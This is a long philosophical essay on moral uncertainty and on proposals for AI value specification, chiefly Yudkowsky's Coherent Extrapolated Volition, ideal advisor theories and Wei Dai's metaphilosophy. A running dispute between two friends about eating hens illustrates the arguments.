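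| Offer | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Second | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Third | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Accepting is right according to two of the three theories each time, so she accepts every offer. But according to all three theories, she should have refused them all. This is an unusually good way to find an error at the meta level, because we can see that something has gone wrong without knowing which theory is true. If she maximised expected choiceworthiness instead, she would not accept all three offers, whatever exchange rate she used, as long as she kept to it. This gives some reason to think that an arbitrary exchange rate is better than none.

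### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Expected choiceworthiness has a different problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose the donor gives a credence of one in a million to a theory on which buying malaria nets is worse than helping the hens by a billion units. This adds 1,000 to the case for the hens, so the original 7 and 6 no longer matter. She ends up following a theory she thinks is almost certainly false. If a theory treats some act as infinitely wrong, any credence above zero in that theory is enough to determine her choice. If two such theories favor opposite choices, she has to subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined.

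She could ignore any theory with a credence below some threshold. But dividing a theory into enough specific versions puts each one below the threshold, which brings back the problem of counting theories. Variance normalisation keeps an unlikely theory's influence small, but it is one of the rules Gustafsson criticises.

Defenders of expected choiceworthiness can reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth living as a believer, and people who reject his argument don't usually give up on expected value in everyday life. The reply is fair, but moral theories make the problem worse. A collapsing bridge can only kill the people on or near it, whereas nothing we observe limits how much can be at stake under a moral theory.

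### Uncertainty about the rule

Since every rule has drawbacks, a reasonable person could be unsure which one to use. She might then look for a rule for choosing between rules, and be unsure about that too. Andrew Sepielli describes this regress in *Should You Look Before You Leap*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, but says he has never felt condemned to act on blind faith because of it. He mostly just does things, and uses a rule about moral rules only "once in a blue moon".

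Tarsney thinks the regress is a serious problem for anyone who holds that a rule applies only to people who accept it. A person who is unsure at every level would then have no rule to follow, so nothing she did could be rational. Being that unsure is not unreasonable, since hardly anyone is certain about morality, let alone about higher-level rules for choosing between rules.

Philip Trammell tried to show that the regress can still yield an answer. Suppose an option is worth 0 on one theory and 12 on another, and a woman gives each theory a credence of one half. She is also evenly split between two rules for combining these values. One takes the average, which is 6, and the other, more cautious rule takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case, which is 3. She is then unsure whether the option is worth 6 or 3. Applying both rules to those two numbers gives 4.5 and 3.75, and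 applying them again gives about 4.13 and 3.94. The values converge on 4, so she can treat the option as worth 4 without deciding which rule is correct.

According to Tarsney, Trammell's result requires strong assumptions. The person must have credence in only finitely many rules at each level, and every rule must give every option a number on a shared scale. When the numbers from the level below differ, each rule's number must also fall strictly between the lowest and the highest. Even then, reaching a single answer may take infinitely many levels and further levels beyond those.

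Tarsney objects that several well-known rules don't fit. My Favourite Theory doesn't compromise, for example, and many moral theories don't supply numbers. This can make a large difference. If the woman replaces her cautious rule with one based only on the worst case, the two numbers are 6 and 0, then 3 and 0, then 1.5 and 0, and the option's value shrinks towards zero. Even a tiny credence in the worst-case rule would have the same effect after enough levels. The shared scale also assumes a solution to the problem of comparing theories.

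Tarsney's solution is that at least one norm binds people whatever they believe about it. He chooses the enkratic principle, which says roughly that people should act on their beliefs about what they have reason to do, and he interprets it as requiring them to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A person's doubts about whether hens matter then affect what it is rational for her to do, but her doubts about the rule don't. He argues that practical rationality consists in responding to beliefs about the reasons for and against one's options, and that doubts about the rules of rationality are not such beliefs. This stops the regress, but a supporter of the Borda rule will probably want a better explanation of why her doubts don't count.

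MacAskill and colleagues are less worried about the regress. They point out that a person who can be uncertain at any given level can't necessarily be uncertain at every level at once, just as any runner could win a race but they couldn't all win. Human minds are also limited, and most people would struggle to understand a question at the fourth level. In the scheme they sketch, a person goes up the levels until she reaches a rule she isn't uncertain about, and she should follow that rule. But she may lack uncertainty about it only because she has never considered it, which would be a strange reason to follow it.

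Their better point is that every theory has to impose something on people who doubt it. Even the principle "Deal with moral uncertainty in whatever way you see fit" applies to people who don't believe it. They add that people still need an answer about ordinary moral uncertainty, however higher-level uncertainty is handled, and that their rule could form part of a fuller theory. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Sepielli makes the more modest claim that it is better to take a leap of faith about how to handle moral uncertainty than about morality itself, and better still to take it one level higher. On this view, the rules make people less reckless but don't guarantee that they are fully rational. Tarsney accepts that this is plausible for human beings, though not for an ideal reasoner.

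### Whether moral risk should worry anyone

Brian Weatherson holds that if some norm has to bind people regardless of what they believe, it could just as well be the true moral theory. This view makes rules for moral uncertainty unnecessary. According to Tarsney, it also implies that someone with compelling reasons to think that eating factory-farmed meat is almost certainly a serious wrong ought to eat it anyway, if doing so is in fact permissible and slightly better for them.

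Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares two women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains syrup but might contain arsenic. Martha wants a steak and has concluded, after studying the arguments, that eating it is almost certainly permissible. He thinks Carla would do something seriously wrong by using the bottle, but that if Martha is right about steak, her remaining doubts give her no reason to order tofu. He admits that his position isn't intuitive.

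He first argues against the principle that it is wrong to do something that might be wrong when another option is definitely permissible. If Martha were sure of this principle, and sure that eating tofu was permissible, she could deduce from a slight doubt about eating steak that it was wrong. So she could never be *almost* sure that eating steak was permissible, which is absurd. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem by using a different word for each level, so that eating steak may be inappropriate for Martha even if it isn't wrong.

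Weatherson's main objection is about motives. Martha has concluded that the cow's interests don't outweigh her dinner, so if she orders the tofu, she must be trying to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, rather than acting for the cow's sake. The philosopher Michael Smith called this motive a fetish, because good people care about honesty, justice and their friends, and not just about doing the right thing. Weatherson compares Martha to Bruce, who would rather play video games with his friends than visit an art gallery, but thinks there is a small chance that higher pleasures contribute more to welfare. Weatherson thinks it would be strange for Bruce to go to the gallery just because it might improve his welfare in a sense he doesn't really believe in.

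MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person cares both about avoiding wrongdoing and about what makes acts wrong. Someone who comes to believe that she is acting wrongly should start to care about whatever makes the act wrong, which would be hard to explain if she didn't care about acting wrongly at all. They also point out that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. This is a significant concession, since uncertainty about whether an act is cowardly can be moral as well as factual. Martha's motive may not be so odd either, since she might care about the cow's pain but be unsure how much weight it deserves.

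D. Moller gives an example that seems to favour caution. The dean of a medical school must choose between two research plans, one with slightly less paperwork. Four of the ten members of his ethics committee consider that plan a moral catastrophe, and everyone agrees that the other is fine. Weatherson replies that the four may know something about the plan's effects that the dean doesn't, in which case he is taking an ordinary factual risk. If they all know the same facts and the four are just committed Kantians, Weatherson thinks the dean can ignore them. His reply is fairly convincing when the dispute is about how to interpret Kant, but less so if the four think that the research animals' pain matters and the dean is only 60% sure that it doesn't.

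Weatherson developed his position in a later book, *Normative Externalism*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that his opponents face a dilemma. If they tell people to follow whatever principles they believe, they end up with radical subjectivism. If they tell people to follow the principles that the evidence supports, they are imposing an external standard too. Tarsney would accept the second description, since his own rule is an external standard, though it still takes people's moral doubts into account.

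If the two friends agree that moral risk matters, they can get closer to deciding what to have for dinner. Suppose the meat-eater is only 10% confident that hens matter. For him, roasting a hen is 1 unit better than making risotto if hens don't matter, because he enjoys it more, and 20 units worse if they do. The expected value of roasting the hen, relative to making risotto, is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so he should make the risotto even though he still thinks the vegetarian is probably wrong. But if he puts the harm at 5 units instead of 20, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and he should roast the hen. So even if the friends don't need to agree on whether hens matter, they still need to agree on how much hens would matter if they did.

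## Coherent extrapolated volition: asking what people would want on reflection

The two friends might let better-informed versions of themselves decide how much hens matter. If somebody could work out what each of them would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking about them for years, the friends could agree now to accept the result. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should work this out for all of humanity and act on whatever people would then agree they wanted.

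Nick Bostrom calls this kind of proposal indirect normativity, which means specifying a process for finding the right goals instead of specifying the goals. Yudkowsky explains the attraction in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post by Muehlhauser and crazy88. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless, but a programmer can define winning exactly, define a good move as one that leads to a win, and then look for ways to approximate that definition. Yudkowsky wanted a definition of what an AI should do that a computer could approximate in the same way.

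Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) defends CEV as a "meta-level approach" to machine ethics. Programming an AI with one normative theory raises philosophical and ethical difficulties, so he thinks designers should build a system that discovers which goals people would want it to have on reflection. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates the worry with the ancient Greeks, who might have told a powerful AI to maximise glorious deaths in battle. The Greeks could not have listed the right values, but they might have noticed that people sometimes change their minds and built an AI that allowed for this.

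### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Other questions require a much longer extrapolation. Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer from some islands where nobody has heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. He might write different AIs depending on how he developed. But even today's Fred wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, although he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

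The AI therefore needs a procedure that starts from a model of someone's mind and works out the person's volition. Calling a procedure by that name doesn't make it a good one. Yudkowsky points out that one could replace Fred with a potted plant and read his wishes from the waving of its leaves. His own procedure asks what people would want if they:

- **knew more**, like Fred with the boxes;
- **thought faster**, like someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler way after another week's thought;
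- **were more the people they wished they were**;
- **had grown up farther together**, since people develop by dealing with one another and not "in a padded cell".

Yudkowsky adds that the AI should count only the desires people would want it to count, and that the whole procedure may be rewritten if people would want that.

In Yudkowsky's example for the third condition, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to stop hating people altogether. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

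This is obviously the right answer about Steve, but the method seems to reach it by following Fred's meta-preference, his preference about his own preferences. Consider a young bandit who pities the people he robs, despises himself for that pity and hopes to outgrow it. Following his meta-preference would remove the pity. Yudkowsky could reply that the bandit would change his mind if he knew more and had grown up with kinder people. Perhaps he would, but then the result depends on how much he learns, and from whom, before he changes his own preferences.

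### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three quantities, which he admitted were ad hoc, to describe how far to trust an extrapolation.

*Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated volition is, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. He would agree with a short-distance volition as soon as he heard it, and with a medium-distance one after a lot of education and argument. A long-distance volition would be incomprehensible to him.

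Yudkowsky thinks people helping their friends should extrapolate only a short distance from what those friends already want, because people extrapolate badly and enjoy running other people's lives. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. He wanted the AI to extrapolate further, but with precautions. People's volitions *cohere* to the extent that many of them strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might prevail over a weak and muddled preference of 60%.

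The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's very distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down.

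Yudkowsky did say how anyone would notice an error. If humanity has no coherent volition, the attempt to extrapolate it should fail visibly and safely. But this protects only against extrapolations that give no clear answer, and a badly chosen procedure might still produce a very clear answer.

### A starting point that may replace itself

Yudkowsky intended CEV as an "initial dynamic" rather than a permanent government. Its purpose was to find out what arrangement people would want, and he expected them to replace it with something else. The programmers would therefore need only a satisfactory first version, which could be used to find a better one.

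He came to this view by avoiding object-level questions. Other people who thought about the morality of AI proposed programming in a few great principles. He asked what would happen if the programmers chose the wrong principles, and began to look for a structure that could correct their mistakes. Once he had a language for describing such structures, he writes, "it became far easier to come up with a solution". This is his own account of how he found his design, which was untested. He also ranked choosing what an AI should do as midway in theoretical difficulty, easier than specifying any goal that doesn't accidentally wipe out humanity but harder than keeping a self-modifying AI's goals stable.

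Yudkowsky acknowledges that self-correction has limits. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he writes, because the first version must already be able to answer extremely complicated questions. It also can't define wisdom as whatever wiser people would say it is, which he compares to asking how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier. The AI can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more, and then ask that better-informed version of you again, but it has to start from you as you are.

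The first version can also be hard to replace. Two days after writing that the AI's influence should depend on how far people agree, Yudkowsky noticed that this rule might prevent people from replacing it, because if they have to compromise on everything, that includes whether to stop compromising. He therefore downgraded the rule to an option that people might choose later.

Yudkowsky rejected extrapolating each individual separately for a similar reason. A collective process can decide to give everyone their own way, but if everyone starts out separate, there is no common process to change the arrangement. He also worried that a six-month-old's own psychology may contain no wish to become an ordinary adult. But a libertarian who thinks it wrong to let a majority overrule anyone will see the collective version as a moral mistake from the start. Yudkowsky accepted that "the decision to hand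 decisions to humanity is still a decision," and that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design it that way.

He also allowed that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard, and he was content with that as long as people ended up in a nice place to live. That would be reassuring if all the places were nice by a standard everyone shares now. The idea that a rough start is enough assumes that good reasoning will correct its own errors, but a process can correct only what it comes to classify as an error.

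### The same information in two orders

A third guest at the friends' dinner, Nadia, has no view about eating hens. Suppose we score her attitude, using positive numbers if she is against it and negative numbers if she is in favour. She will watch a film shot in a chicken shed, which normally raises a viewer's score by 2 points. She will also read a farmer's memoir about the Sunday roasts that kept his family together, which normally lowers a reader's score by 2 points. But anything that goes against the way she already leans has only half its normal effect on her.

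| Order | Start | After the first | After the second | After going over both again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, then memoir | 0 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Memoir, then film | 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Each time Nadia goes over both again, in either order, she moves one more point in the direction she already leans. Her values have settled, and she has seen the same material either way, but she ends up a vegetarian in one case and a contented meat-eater in the other.

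Whether Nadia's resistance is a bias that extrapolation should remove or a sign of character depends on a normative assumption about what good reflection is like. Without the resistance, she would end at 0 in either order. If she were forming beliefs about facts, the effect of order would be a bias, since someone who updates by the rules of probability reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. But those rules don't determine how a film should change what a person *cares* about, and resisting what goes against one's commitments isn't always a mistake. Someone who values honesty, for example, has reason to be wary of a charming argument for lying.

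Yudkowsky would probably have the AI consider both orders and report a large spread. The AI would then not intervene and people would go on eating hens, which favours one of the friends. Giving every order equal weight isn't neutral either. Suppose we cut the film into two halves, worth 1 point each. The memoir can now come before, between or after them. Nadia ends at −1 if it comes first and at +1 in the other two cases, so she is now against eating hens in two orders out of three. My Favourite Theory has the same problem when one theory is split into two versions.

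Asking Nadia which order she prefers may not help. Once her views have settled, she will probably approve of whichever order produced them, and at the start she has no view about hens that would give her a reason to choose. Whoever designs the extrapolation has to choose for her. If the designer knows where each order leads, choosing one is hard to distinguish from choosing what to think about hens.

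The steps of the extrapolation can also be taken in different orders. Fred could learn more before or after he becomes the person he wished to be. Yudkowsky suggested trying one order and, if people's wishes didn't cohere, trying one other before giving up. He kept the number of attempts small so that programmers couldn't go through dozens of definitions until they found one they liked. But if both orders would produce coherent but different answers, the result depends on which order the programmers happened to list first.

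None of this matters much for questions on which nearly every order leads to the same answer, such as whether to replace humanity with paperclips. For those, a rough starting point may well be enough. Nobody knows how many moral questions are like that, but the ones people have argued about for centuries seem the least likely to be.

### Advisers who know too much

Philosophers had long used a similar idea to explain what is good for a person. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. Later accounts, such as Peter Railton's in 1986, appeal instead to what a fully informed version of someone would want her actual self to want. Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain the change with an example. A woman who wants to see a film should look up when it starts. A fully informed version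 of her wouldn't want to look it up, because she would already know, but she would *advise* the actual woman to do so.

Rosati (1995) called these "Ideal Advisor" theories. They concern what is good for one person, whereas ideal-observer theories concern morality in general. Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind Ideal Advisor theories. The first is that a person's good must have something to do with what moves her. The second is that what would move her if she were well informed is a better guide to her good than what moves her now.

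The two intuitions conflict when the adviser becomes very unlike the person she advises. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, discusses two of her arguments along these lines. The first concerns a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to know fully how this makes them feel. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would like her to.

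Beaulieu (1997) answers that people are motivated partly by their ideals about what kind of person to be. This is close to Yudkowsky's third condition, but it works only if the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, since otherwise the adviser is still a stranger to her.

Rosati's second argument is that no such adviser could exist. A life of sympathy and a life of cheerful obtuseness are hard to compare because each develops some of a person's sensibilities and stifles others. To appreciate both fully, the adviser would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this raises awkward problems but doesn't show that the adviser is impossible. He adds that Rosati might accept a theory requiring only that people know all they are *capable* of knowing. That seems a sensible retreat, although it makes the answer depend more on what a person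 is like at the start.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that such accounts are unworkable. He argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. To get around this problem, he imagines an adviser who lives every possible life in turn, forgets each one before starting the next, and finally remembers them all. Muehlhauser and crazy88 apply his four objections to CEV.

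The first is **too many voices**. The adviser's views change over time, so a person has many ideal advisers, who may disagree. Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply with a version of Bostrom's parliament. The AI would model many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. But somebody has to choose the members, and if most of the possible paths would drive the person insane, a random selection would fill the parliament with insane versions of that person. One reader also asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when nobody thinks it finally settles conflicts between people.

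Sobel's second objection is about **memory**. Suddenly remembering a life, along with thousands of others, may be so unlike living it that the adviser misjudges it. The parliament avoids this problem because its members don't need amnesia, but none of them has lived all the lives, so they may misjudge the ones they missed. Yudkowsky questions whether living a life is the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to give him some for that reason. He would rather judge possible futures by the values he has now. This is a good answer to Sobel, but it gives even more influence to where the extrapolation starts.

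The third objection is that the process might drive the adviser **mad**. In *Against utilitarianism*, gwern dismisses this as anthropomorphism, and it does seem the weakest of the four, because an AI that predicts how people would judge different lives needn't suffer a breakdown. Sobel's defenders could say that a judge who can take in every possible life without strain is no longer much like the person whose good is in question. Sobel, as quoted in Murphy (1999), thinks the limitations these theories remove help give people their capacity to value things as they do.

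Finally, the adviser might think her actual self **better off dead**. Having known perfection, she might see an ordinary life as people see life after severe brain damage. Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that a parliament may not prevent this. Yudkowsky attributes the problem to a habit of judging everything as a gain or loss relative to one's current position. People typically feel a loss at least twice as strongly as an equal gain. This already makes their preferences inconsistent, so a good extrapolation would have to remove the habit anyway. Another reader wondered why a capable adviser wouldn't recommend improving the person's life instead of ending it.

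Muehlhauser and crazy88 also reply more generally that CEV can tolerate some mistakes because it is only supposed to help an AI find out what is good. Ideal-adviser theories try to define what is good for someone, so a single wrong answer can refute them. gwern similarly objects that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, a standard that no moral system could meet.

This answers many clever counterexamples, but if Nadia's volition depends on which order the designer picks, there may be no correct answer for the AI to approximate. David Enoch, in a passage that one of gwern's readers quotes, asks why anyone who thinks our attitudes *make* things valuable should care about improving those attitudes first. People charge the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Fred can easily answer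 Enoch that he wanted the diamond all along and was simply wrong about the box, but Nadia can't give that answer because she wasn't wrong about anything.

### Combining people who still disagree

Suppose every individual did have a single, settled volition. People might still want different things, and the AI would have to combine their wishes.

The simplest policy is for the AI to act only where people agree. According to the Arbital article, nearly everyone would agree that nobody should be turned into paperclips, but not on the best pizza topping. The AI should therefore prevent the first and let people choose their own toppings. This works well for pizza, but the vegetarian wants to choose her own dinner and also wants her friend not to kill a hen, which he will do if the AI does nothing.

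On Arbital's account, the vegetarian may still get what she wants, because the strength of people's wishes counts. Once superintelligent AI has made everyone rich, few people will gain much from hurting animals, so a small minority who strongly object should be enough to stop it. This is a guess about what people would want, though it may be right. It also assumes that the AI can compare the strength of the vegetarian's wish with her friend's. The same exchange-rate problem arises in moral uncertainty, where the comparison is between theories instead of people.

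The hen gets no direct say. The Arbital article gives three reasons for extrapolating only living humans and not other mammals, and they would apply to hens as well. First, if animals matter, people's volitions will protect them anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might want very strange things. Third, animals aren't sponsoring the project or threatening to oppose it. The article admits that the first two reasons would equally justify the builders in extrapolating only themselves, so the case for including all living humans but no other animals has to rest mainly on the third.

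Leaving out hens makes some sense as a way to avoid a fight over who controls the AI, because hens can't take part in one. But the article also includes infants and tribes that have never heard of AI, even though they can't object either, partly because the builders would be jerks to ignore powerless people. The vegetarian will naturally ask why the same reasoning doesn't apply to hens. A commenter listed other groups that people might want to count, such as the dead, future generations and all creatures that an AI could extrapolate, and doubted that living humans were an obvious place to stop.

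A majority of humanity might also turn out to be selfish even on reflection. Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that 80% of people might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone with enough computing power create minds and torture them. He refused to write a bill of rights into the first version, because he expected to get several of the rights wrong. The Arbital article later suggests a check:

1. Extrapolate everyone's combined volition.
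2. Extrapolate the volition of the people who contributed to the project, and let it accept or reject the first result.
3. If it rejects the result, extrapolate everyone again, but leave out the parts of people that would ignore the welfare and wishes of others if they had unchecked power.
4. Give the contributors' volition another vote. If it still says no, shut down.

This seems wiser than running the first version unchecked, but it gives the builders a veto. Step 3 also makes concern for others part of the method, and a thoroughly selfish person rejects that moral principle.

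The bargaining method can also go badly wrong. Members of Bostrom's original parliament know that if they fail to agree, a lottery will make one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a problem with this if 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Suppose each of the other 99% values a good future at 1, an empty one at 0 and the hell at −100. If talks break down, each of them can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than an empty future. They would do better to give the 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to create the hell. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from such a lottery. He had earlier called Bostrom's parliament the best model yet offered for the conflicting voices within one person.

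Cederborg found this mistake without first settling what is right, because nearly everyone can see that the outcome is terrible. The mistake was still easy to miss, and mistakes with less obviously bad outcomes would be even easier to miss.

### Agreeing before anyone sees the answer

CEV's supporters hope that people who disagree about morality can still agree on CEV. The Arbital article compares such people to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both might accept one that works out the mass from the evidence.

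Yudkowsky's more provocative version, from 2004, imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building an AI and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in their position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he wouldn't. They might advise him not to trust his present opinions, to extrapolate a wiser version of himself and to include everyone else in the extrapolation. If that is good advice for him, they should follow it too, and Yudkowsky says he follows the advice he would give them.

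It is a good argument against programming in one's own opinions. But the programmers in the story accept the method because they expect everyone to accept Islam eventually, and Yudkowsky says he wouldn't want them to discover that "we'll all end up as atheists". The scientists, by contrast, would presumably each accept a careful measurement that went against them. The Arbital article concedes that agreement is easier before the AI has an answer, or if it doesn't reveal the answer. If the parties would stop agreeing once they learned the answer, their agreement hasn't settled much.

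Somebody may need to look at the answer anyway, in case the extrapolation has gone wrong. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted future and either approve or veto it. But he saw that the judge might veto real moral progress. The America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800, and its interracial marriages would have horrified even most abolitionists. Yet if nobody looks, a fault in the procedure could destroy everything. The judge has to tell moral progress from a malfunction, using only the values that the extrapolation was supposed to improve on.

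The Arbital article restricts CEV to builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI very complicated goals. It recommends that the first advanced AI carry out limited tasks, and leaves CEV as something people might agree to try with the second. One reason is that even terms like "know more" are hard to define without relying on values, so an AI might first have to learn from people what they mean by them, which raises the separate problem of inferring people's present preferences. Yudkowsky went further in his 2023 note. He wrote that anyone who couldn't be relied on to spot the flaw in Bostrom's lottery, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV. He added that humans of present intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it at all, even with a long time to think about it.

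## Understanding philosophical reasoning well enough to automate it

CEV can't start without an account of good reflection. Nadia became a vegetarian or a contented meat-eater depending on the order in which she took in the same material, and nobody could show which order was better. Wei Dai thinks people should work on this problem directly, by learning what people do when they reason about philosophical questions, and what makes them do it well, in enough detail that an AI could do it too. This work is called metaphilosophy, and if it succeeded it would help with puzzles about consciousness and rational choice as well as ethics.

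In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai treats philosophy as the way people handle questions for which they have no established method. It may work on any subject, but it is slow. One person can spend a lifetime on a philosophical problem without gaining much confidence in the answer, and humanity has spent thousands of years on some problems. Dai concludes that people should use philosophy to find faster methods instead of using it on object-level questions. He thinks philosophers have done this before, when they stopped trying to answer individual questions about nature and worked on how science should proceed. They did the same for mathematics with logic and for choices with decision theory. In Dai's view, the remaining step is to apply philosophy to itself.

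Mathematics and physics produced results before anyone had a precise account of their methods. Mathematicians had been proving theorems for two thousand years before Frege and Hilbert said exactly what a formal proof was, and Newton explained the tides without a settled philosophy of science. Both subjects already had many results that hardly anyone doubted, so people who studied method could ask how those results had been reached. Rawls recommended the same order for ethics. However, people who study philosophical method have far fewer undisputed results to work from.

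One of Dai's readers objected that philosophy doesn't solve problems, but is good at asking questions and separating out manageable pieces for a science to answer. Another replied that physics is part of philosophy and has found plenty of answers. They may only disagree about what counts as philosophy, but the exchange points to a weakness in Dai's precedent. Once people find a good method for some kind of question, they usually stop calling it philosophy. The remaining questions have resisted every method so far, so past successes are weak evidence that the rest will be solved.

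### An answer that may still change

Dai compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine, a kind of computer that Jürgen Schmidhuber described. Unlike an ordinary program, which prints its answer and stops, a General Turing Machine can go back and change what it has printed. It counts as solving a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the final output is correct, even if it runs forever and never indicates that it has finished.

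A short program could solve Goldbach's conjecture in this sense. It prints "true" and then checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, looking for an even number that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it changes the output to "false". The final answer is certain to be correct, and the program changes it at most once. But anyone who sees "true" on the screen learns only that the program hasn't found a counterexample yet.

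We can prove that this program ends up with the right answer. Philosophers can also change their minds any number of times, but nobody has proved anything similar about them.

Someone who depended on such a machine would want to find out how it worked. If they couldn't, Dai thinks they would surround it with layers of protection. Protecting philosophy might mean stopping technological progress by worldwide agreement, or having AIs take their goals from simulated humans who live somewhere safe. These drastic measures would only buy time for a process that may take centuries.

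Dai calls an AI "white-box" if its designers understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. A "black-box" AI solves philosophical problems by using the minds of one or more human philosophers, without its designers knowing what those philosophers are doing. An AI could also mix the two, for example by learning from human philosophers with the help of a partial theory. A black box sounds easier to build, but its designers still have to choose the philosophers. An AI that uses Hare's mind may well conclude that everything comes down to preferences, while one that uses Kant's won't. The friends who disagree about hens could easily have the same disagreement over which philosophers to choose.

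The designers might instead train an AI on what philosophers visibly do. Dai explains why this is difficult with a model of philosophical reasoning in three parts:

- **A.** People propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- **B.** They evaluate the ones they have.
- **C.** What they have already considered changes how they do A and B in future.

Part B looks the easiest to copy. Designers could train an AI judge on philosophers' verdicts and then have a computer search for the arguments the judge rates highest. Suppose the judge badly overrates only one argument in a million. Someone who reads a hundred arguments will probably never see one of these, but a search through a billion will find about a thousand and rank them near the top because the judge overrates them.

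Leaving out part C causes a different problem. A woman who reads the old defences of slavery might notice how often they appeal to what is natural, and from then on trust such appeals less, including the argument that eating meat is natural for humans. A copy of her judgement from the week before would still rate that argument as persuasive. Training on her verdicts might not capture the change either, because the verdicts don't reveal the thinking behind them.

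Dai thought machine learning would struggle with part C for this reason, and with part A because there are too few examples to learn from. Language models now produce many pages of philosophical argument, so part A looks more achievable than it did in 2019. But it is much harder to tell whether an AI that argues like a philosopher would reach the same conclusions as people after a thousand years of arguing.

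### Factoring 8051

A commenter pointed out to Dai that a solution at the meta level is also, trivially, a solution at the object level. Dai agreed, but said that working at the meta level still seemed the easier way to reach one. Similarly, someone who needs to factor a large number will do much better looking for a factoring algorithm than trying to factor the number directly.

Take 8051. The obvious approach is to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but the first prime that works is the twenty-third. Pierre de Fermat had a method that is much quicker here. Look for a square that exceeds 8051 by another square. The first square above 8051 is 90², or 8100, and 8100 − 8051 = 49 = 7². Since a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b),

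8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms this. Someone who thought Fermat was a fraud could do the multiplication and would have to accept the factors.

Multiplication also helps people judge factoring methods, because they can use it to check the answers. By comparing methods this way, people learned which ones suit which numbers. To factor 8061 into 3 × 2687, for example, Fermat's method has to try 1,256 squares, while dividing by small primes works on the second attempt. Even so, nobody has published a method that lets ordinary computers factor very large numbers quickly, and much of the encryption on the internet depends on this. So the analogy shows that a good method is worth having, but not that one is easy to find.

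Suppose somebody gives the two friends a method for answering moral questions, and according to this method it is wrong to eat the hen. They need a check that, like multiplication, doesn't depend on the method and that both accepted beforehand.

They could test the method on cases where they already agree, such as burning babies for fun. This would rule out some terrible methods, but many methods that imply burning babies is wrong give different answers about hens. Similarly, someone who checks only the last digit of 73 × 107 could accept 8051, when the answer is 7811.

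They could see whether the answer convinces them once they have thought about it, but flattery and clever rhetoric can convince people too. Or they could try several methods and see whether the answers agree. Agreement would be decent evidence if the methods were independent, but most methods in ethics rely on the same people's intuitions.

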